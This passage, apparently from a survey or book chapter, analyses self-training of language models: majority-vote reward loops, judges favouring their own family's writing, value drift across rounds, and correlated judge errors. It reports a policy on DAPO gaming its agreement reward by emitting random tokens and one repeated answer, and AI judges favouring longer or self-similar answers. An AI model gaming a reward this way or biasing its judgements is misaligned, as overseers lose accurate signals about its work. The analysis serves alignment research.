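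This worked well for a while. The experiments used three sets of competition problems for training and three others for testing. At its best, the policy was about twice as accurate as the original model, whichever set it had trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a policy trained with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, is harder and contains more than 17,000 problems. On this set, the policy reached about three-quarters of the final performance achieved by training with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. Its reward jumped just as its accuracy fell. The model had started to write an essentially random string of tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier sets eventually caused a collapse too.

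The collapse happened because the reward measures only whether the answers agree. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem therefore earns the maximum reward. The penalty for drifting from the original model did little to prevent this because its coefficient was only 0.001. At that value, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^1000 in the formula for the best policy.

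Shafayat and colleagues found that training stayed stable when they took the original model's majority answers once, before training, and used them as labels throughout. In this experiment, training was less stable when they updated the labeler, and the policy improved by about the same amount.

Training on easier problems also helped. The experimenters kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's answers agreed most often, which they could identify without knowing the correct answers. The policy then went through these problems three times without collapsing and did about as well as one trained with correct answers on the full set. However, its reward quickly settled at around 0.9 out of 1, so it could gain little more by cheating or by learning. The base version of Qwen3 14B, a larger model, also collapsed on the full DAPO set but not on the easier part.

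The outcome also depends on whether new problems keep arriving. In another test, the model trained directly on the 30 problems of a maths competition, without the answers. It soon settled on one answer to each problem, so every attempt at a problem earned the same reward and learning stopped. Accuracy levelled off slightly above that of a majority vote among the original model's answers. With thousands of new problems, the model's attempts always disagree on some of them, and giving the same answer to every problem eventually becomes the easiest way to remove that disagreement.

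Open-ended requests have no final answer to vote on. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, the updated model labeled the answers for another round of training. GPT-4 again preferred the newer model, though by a smaller margin, and the answers again grew longer. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) attributed the quick saturation of such training to a judge that improves too little. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, they also had a model judge its own judgments and trained it on the better ones. Its win rates rose over several rounds, but the same model was still evaluating its own judgments, and another model decided the wins.

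### Closed loops compared with an answer key

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) asked how closely a model given only questions can match one trained with correct answers. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is who from what the characters say about one another. Every puzzle has one correct solution, and adding characters makes it harder.

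Their main model was Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. It judged each of its answers several times, and the experimenters kept only those on which the verdicts mostly agreed. They paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model with DPO. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with an answer key in place of the verdicts. The training puzzles had two or three characters, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

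| Training | Accuracy on all puzzles | Accuracy with 6–8 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round with its own verdicts | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Two rounds with its own verdicts | 43.3% | 20.3% |
| Three rounds with its own verdicts | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| One round with the answer key | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| One round with its own verdicts, then one with the key | 53.2% | 30.2% |
| Two rounds with its own verdicts, then one with the key | 52.6% | 25.0% |

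One round of training with the answer key improved the model more than three rounds without it did. After one round of self-training, a second round added 2.6 points if the model used its own verdicts and 12.5 points if it used the key.

The small gain from the third round of self-training may not be real. Qi and colleagues tried four cutoffs for how strongly the verdicts had to agree, and 44.1 per cent is the best of the four results. The four results average 42.4 per cent, below the 43.3 per cent at which the third round started. A developer without an answer key couldn't have known which cutoff to choose. So self-training in this experiment also seems to have stopped improving the model after about two rounds, as it did for Song and colleagues on arithmetic.

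Another comparison suggests that self-training can replace some of the early training on correct answers. The experimenters trained the model on the easiest puzzles and then on puzzles with four or five characters. Using the answer key in both stages gave 53.3 per cent, and so did using the model's own verdicts on the easiest puzzles and the key on the harder ones. Using the key on the easiest puzzles and the model's own verdicts on the harder ones gave 48.0 per cent at best. On this evidence, a developer with a limited supply of correct answers would do better to use them on problems that the model can't yet judge well.

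The closed loop that came closest to matching training with the answer key used a larger model and more detailed feedback. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 revised its rejected answers in response to its own comments, and the training pairs came from revisions that turned a rejected answer into an accepted one. Its accuracy rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for training with the answer key. However, the version trained with the key seems to have learned only from unrevised answers, so the two differ in more than the source of the labels. The same method didn't help the 1-billion-parameter model, partly because its revisions often spoiled correct answers.

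The gains were also much smaller outside the puzzles. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 more varied reasoning questions, its accuracy rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent on one maths test and from 84.5 to 87.4 per cent on another about tables, but barely changed on grade-school maths. They suspect that flawed reasoning is harder for a model to recognise in open-ended answers, but couldn't check because they had no answer key for those questions.

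In their puzzle experiments, self-training raised the accuracy of single answers but left pass@32 almost unchanged, which fits the theory of sharpening. Song and colleagues saw pass@k fall, and the strict filter on uncertain verdicts may be one reason for the difference.

### Self-preference

Repeated self-training can go wrong even if the labeler judges every sum correctly. If the labeler favors writing that resembles its own, each round of training produces more of that writing.

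Panickssery, Bowman and Feng gave early evidence of this tendency in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Language models could often tell their own summaries from other writers' and tended to score their own higher. Fine-tuning that made a model better at recognising its own text also made it favour that text more.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models judged the same pairs. For pairs that included an answer from a judge's own model family, the paper compared that judge's choices with those of people and unrelated judges.

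In nine of the 12 combinations of judge and related writer, the judge favoured the related model's answers by between 5.2 and 11.0 points, with the largest figure for GPT-5 judging GPT-4. But GPT-4o-mini marked down GPT-4's answers by 7.0 points while favouring its own by 10.0, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 marked its own down slightly.

Self-preference was strongest for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3), and weakest for safety (1.7). The low safety figure is only limited reassurance, because people declared a tie on safety in about 95 per cent of pairs, which left little to disagree about. Still, the pattern suggests that self-preference matters most where there is no answer key to check judgements against.

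These figures don't translate directly into self-training. If a labeler adds five points to everything its own family writes, both answers in a pair gain five points and their ranking stays the same. Self-preference distorts training on a policy's own answers only if some of them are more familiar to the labeler than others. That is likely, because a model's answers vary in how closely they resemble its usual writing.

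The wifi example shows how quickly such a preference could compound. When the labeler scored answers purely by how probable they were, one round raised the bad answer's share from 70 to 84 per cent. If later rounds keep the same price on drifting but measure it from the policy of the round before, the share grows as follows:

| Rounds | Labeler fixed at the original model | Labeler updated every round |
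|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 93% | 97% |
| 3 | 97% | 99.9% |

A fixed labeler multiplies the odds by the same number in each round, while an updated labeler squares them because it learns to favor what the policy has just learned to write. No real labeler is this simple, but the comparison is another reason to keep the labeler fixed.

Judges also share biases that aren't specific to one model family. Ten of the 12 judges in PRIMEAPE chose the longer answer more often than people did, and the difference on overall quality was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. A judge's explanations give little warning of such errors. When a judge's verdict was wrong, human readers who saw only the explanation could tell which verdict the judge had given in 87 per cent of cases. Those explanations were consistent with the wrong verdicts, so a consistency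 check would not have caught the errors.

### Drift in values

Song and colleagues, Shafayat and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues all compared answers with an answer key. Their experiments show how accuracy changes over many rounds, but they can't show whether a model's values also change.

Values would probably drift differently, because an error in arithmetic eventually shows up in a test, while a shift in taste may not count as an error at all. Suppose the labeler accepts 60 per cent of the blunt replies and 40 per cent of the gentle ones from the policy whose replies to people in distress start out half blunt and half gentle. If those rates hold, the share of blunt replies rises to 60 per cent after one round, 77 after three and 88 after five. Readers would lose the original variety whichever kind they prefer, and training would saturate only when there were hardly any gentle replies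 left to reject.

How far such a shift can go depends on which model the drift penalty uses as its reference. If the reference is the original model in every round and the labeler stays fixed, the best possible policy is the same no matter how many rounds there are. If the reference is the previous round's policy, the shifts add up. In Young's linear theory, each round adds another copy of the labeler's direction to the writer's. For the good writer and poor labeler in the earlier example, the cosine with true safety falls from 0.80 to 0.58 after one round, 0.49 after two and 0.44 after three.

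The closest thing to an observed case of such drift comes from long training within a single round. Bai and colleagues' overtrained policies gave harsh answers and stock reassurances, which greatly exaggerated some of the labeler's preferences. A reward model contributed to this, so it isn't clean evidence of how a labeler behaves when it is updated over several rounds.

### Labelers with different mistakes

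The optimistic calculation at the start of this section, in which three rounds with one labeler made 84 per cent of the accepted answers right, does hold for three labelers whose mistakes are independent. Suppose each labeler accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If a policy is right 40 per cent of the time, about 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones out of every 100 pass all three labelers, so 84 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If the three labelers always make the same mistakes, the figure is 57 per cent.

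*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety methods in general. If ten methods each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures always coincide, all ten will fail together one time in ten, and nine of the methods add no protection. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how much its mistakes differ from the first's.

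A stronger labeler is the simplest source of outside judgment. Song and colleagues found that, for a single round, the gap grew with the size of the labeler. But when they had the 72-billion Qwen-1.5 model label the 7-billion model's answers over several rounds, pass@k for large k fell much as it had under self-training. The larger model still accepted wrong answers to some questions, and the smaller model converged on them. A stronger labeler should leave fewer such questions, so it probably raises the limit without removing it. Developers of the most capable models also have no stronger labeler to use.

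Another option is to combine several labelers, but Mikhailov and colleagues found that the simplest method, a majority vote, did not beat the best single judge. They scored judges on a scale that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie). The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4. A vote among the five best judges scored 48.9, and votes among nine and 12 judges did worse.

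The judges often made the same mistakes. The top five agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. On 8.9 per cent of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. Given their individual accuracies, this would have happened on only about 0.6 per cent if their errors had been independent. Across all 12 judges, pairs from the same family agreed only slightly more often than other pairs, so choosing a labeler from another company doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

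Some of this overlap may come from the human labels. One annotator labeled each comparison, and a second person only reviewed the label. Whenever an annotator made an unusual choice, five sensible judges would have appeared to share an error. In more than half of the unanimous errors, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie, which is a mild disagreement.

Weighted combinations can do better than votes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) describes Weaver, a method that estimates the accuracy of many weak judges and reward models, mostly from how they agree with one another, and gives more weight to the better ones. On reasoning and maths questions, it picked out right answers considerably more often than unweighted combinations did. This is consistent with the results from PRIMEAPE, where the questions were largely matters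 of opinion and every vote counted equally. But a method that infers accuracy from agreement tends to give more weight to judges that share a bias, which is the main danger on questions of taste.

### Answer keys and human labels

An answer key does not depend on the policy's preferences. It prevented the loss of variety in Song and colleagues' experiment, and it kept accuracy rising on DAPO after Shafayat and colleagues' majority vote had led to collapse. But it usually checks only the final answer, so it may reward a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

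Even a little of this kind of information can help a lot if developers use it to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, about 170, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. The policy was then close to its best on the other test sets too. The experimenters used the correct answers only to detect when the model's own reward had stopped tracking accuracy, never as training data.

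For values and taste, the corresponding check has to come from people. Lee and colleagues found that combining human labels with a model's labels gave no improvement over human labels alone, even though people and models should make different mistakes. They think other ways of combining the two might help.

Their other results suggest a possible reason. The two kinds of label produced policies of very similar quality. For summaries, raters preferred the policy trained on human labels to its starting point 73 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the policy trained on AI labels. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each half of the time. If a small policy already learns most of what it can from either kind of label, adding more of either will help little.

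The two sources did differ on harmlessness. Raters judged 88 per cent of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76 per cent after training on human labels, compared with 64 per cent for the starting model. Adding human labels to the AI labels could have made the AI-trained policy worse by this measure. But a model may also apply a narrower idea of harm more consistently than a crowd of annotators, and the raters' yes-or-no question about each answer wouldn't show what the policy had lost in becoming more harmless.

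The mixing experiment also covered only one round of training, in which extra AI labels added nothing measurable to a large set of human ones. A saturated loop differs because its labeler accepts nearly everything the policy now writes, including the mistakes. Lee and colleagues didn't test this case, but a few hundred human judgments of those answers might help more than thousands collected before training, as correct answers did on the knights and knaves puzzles.
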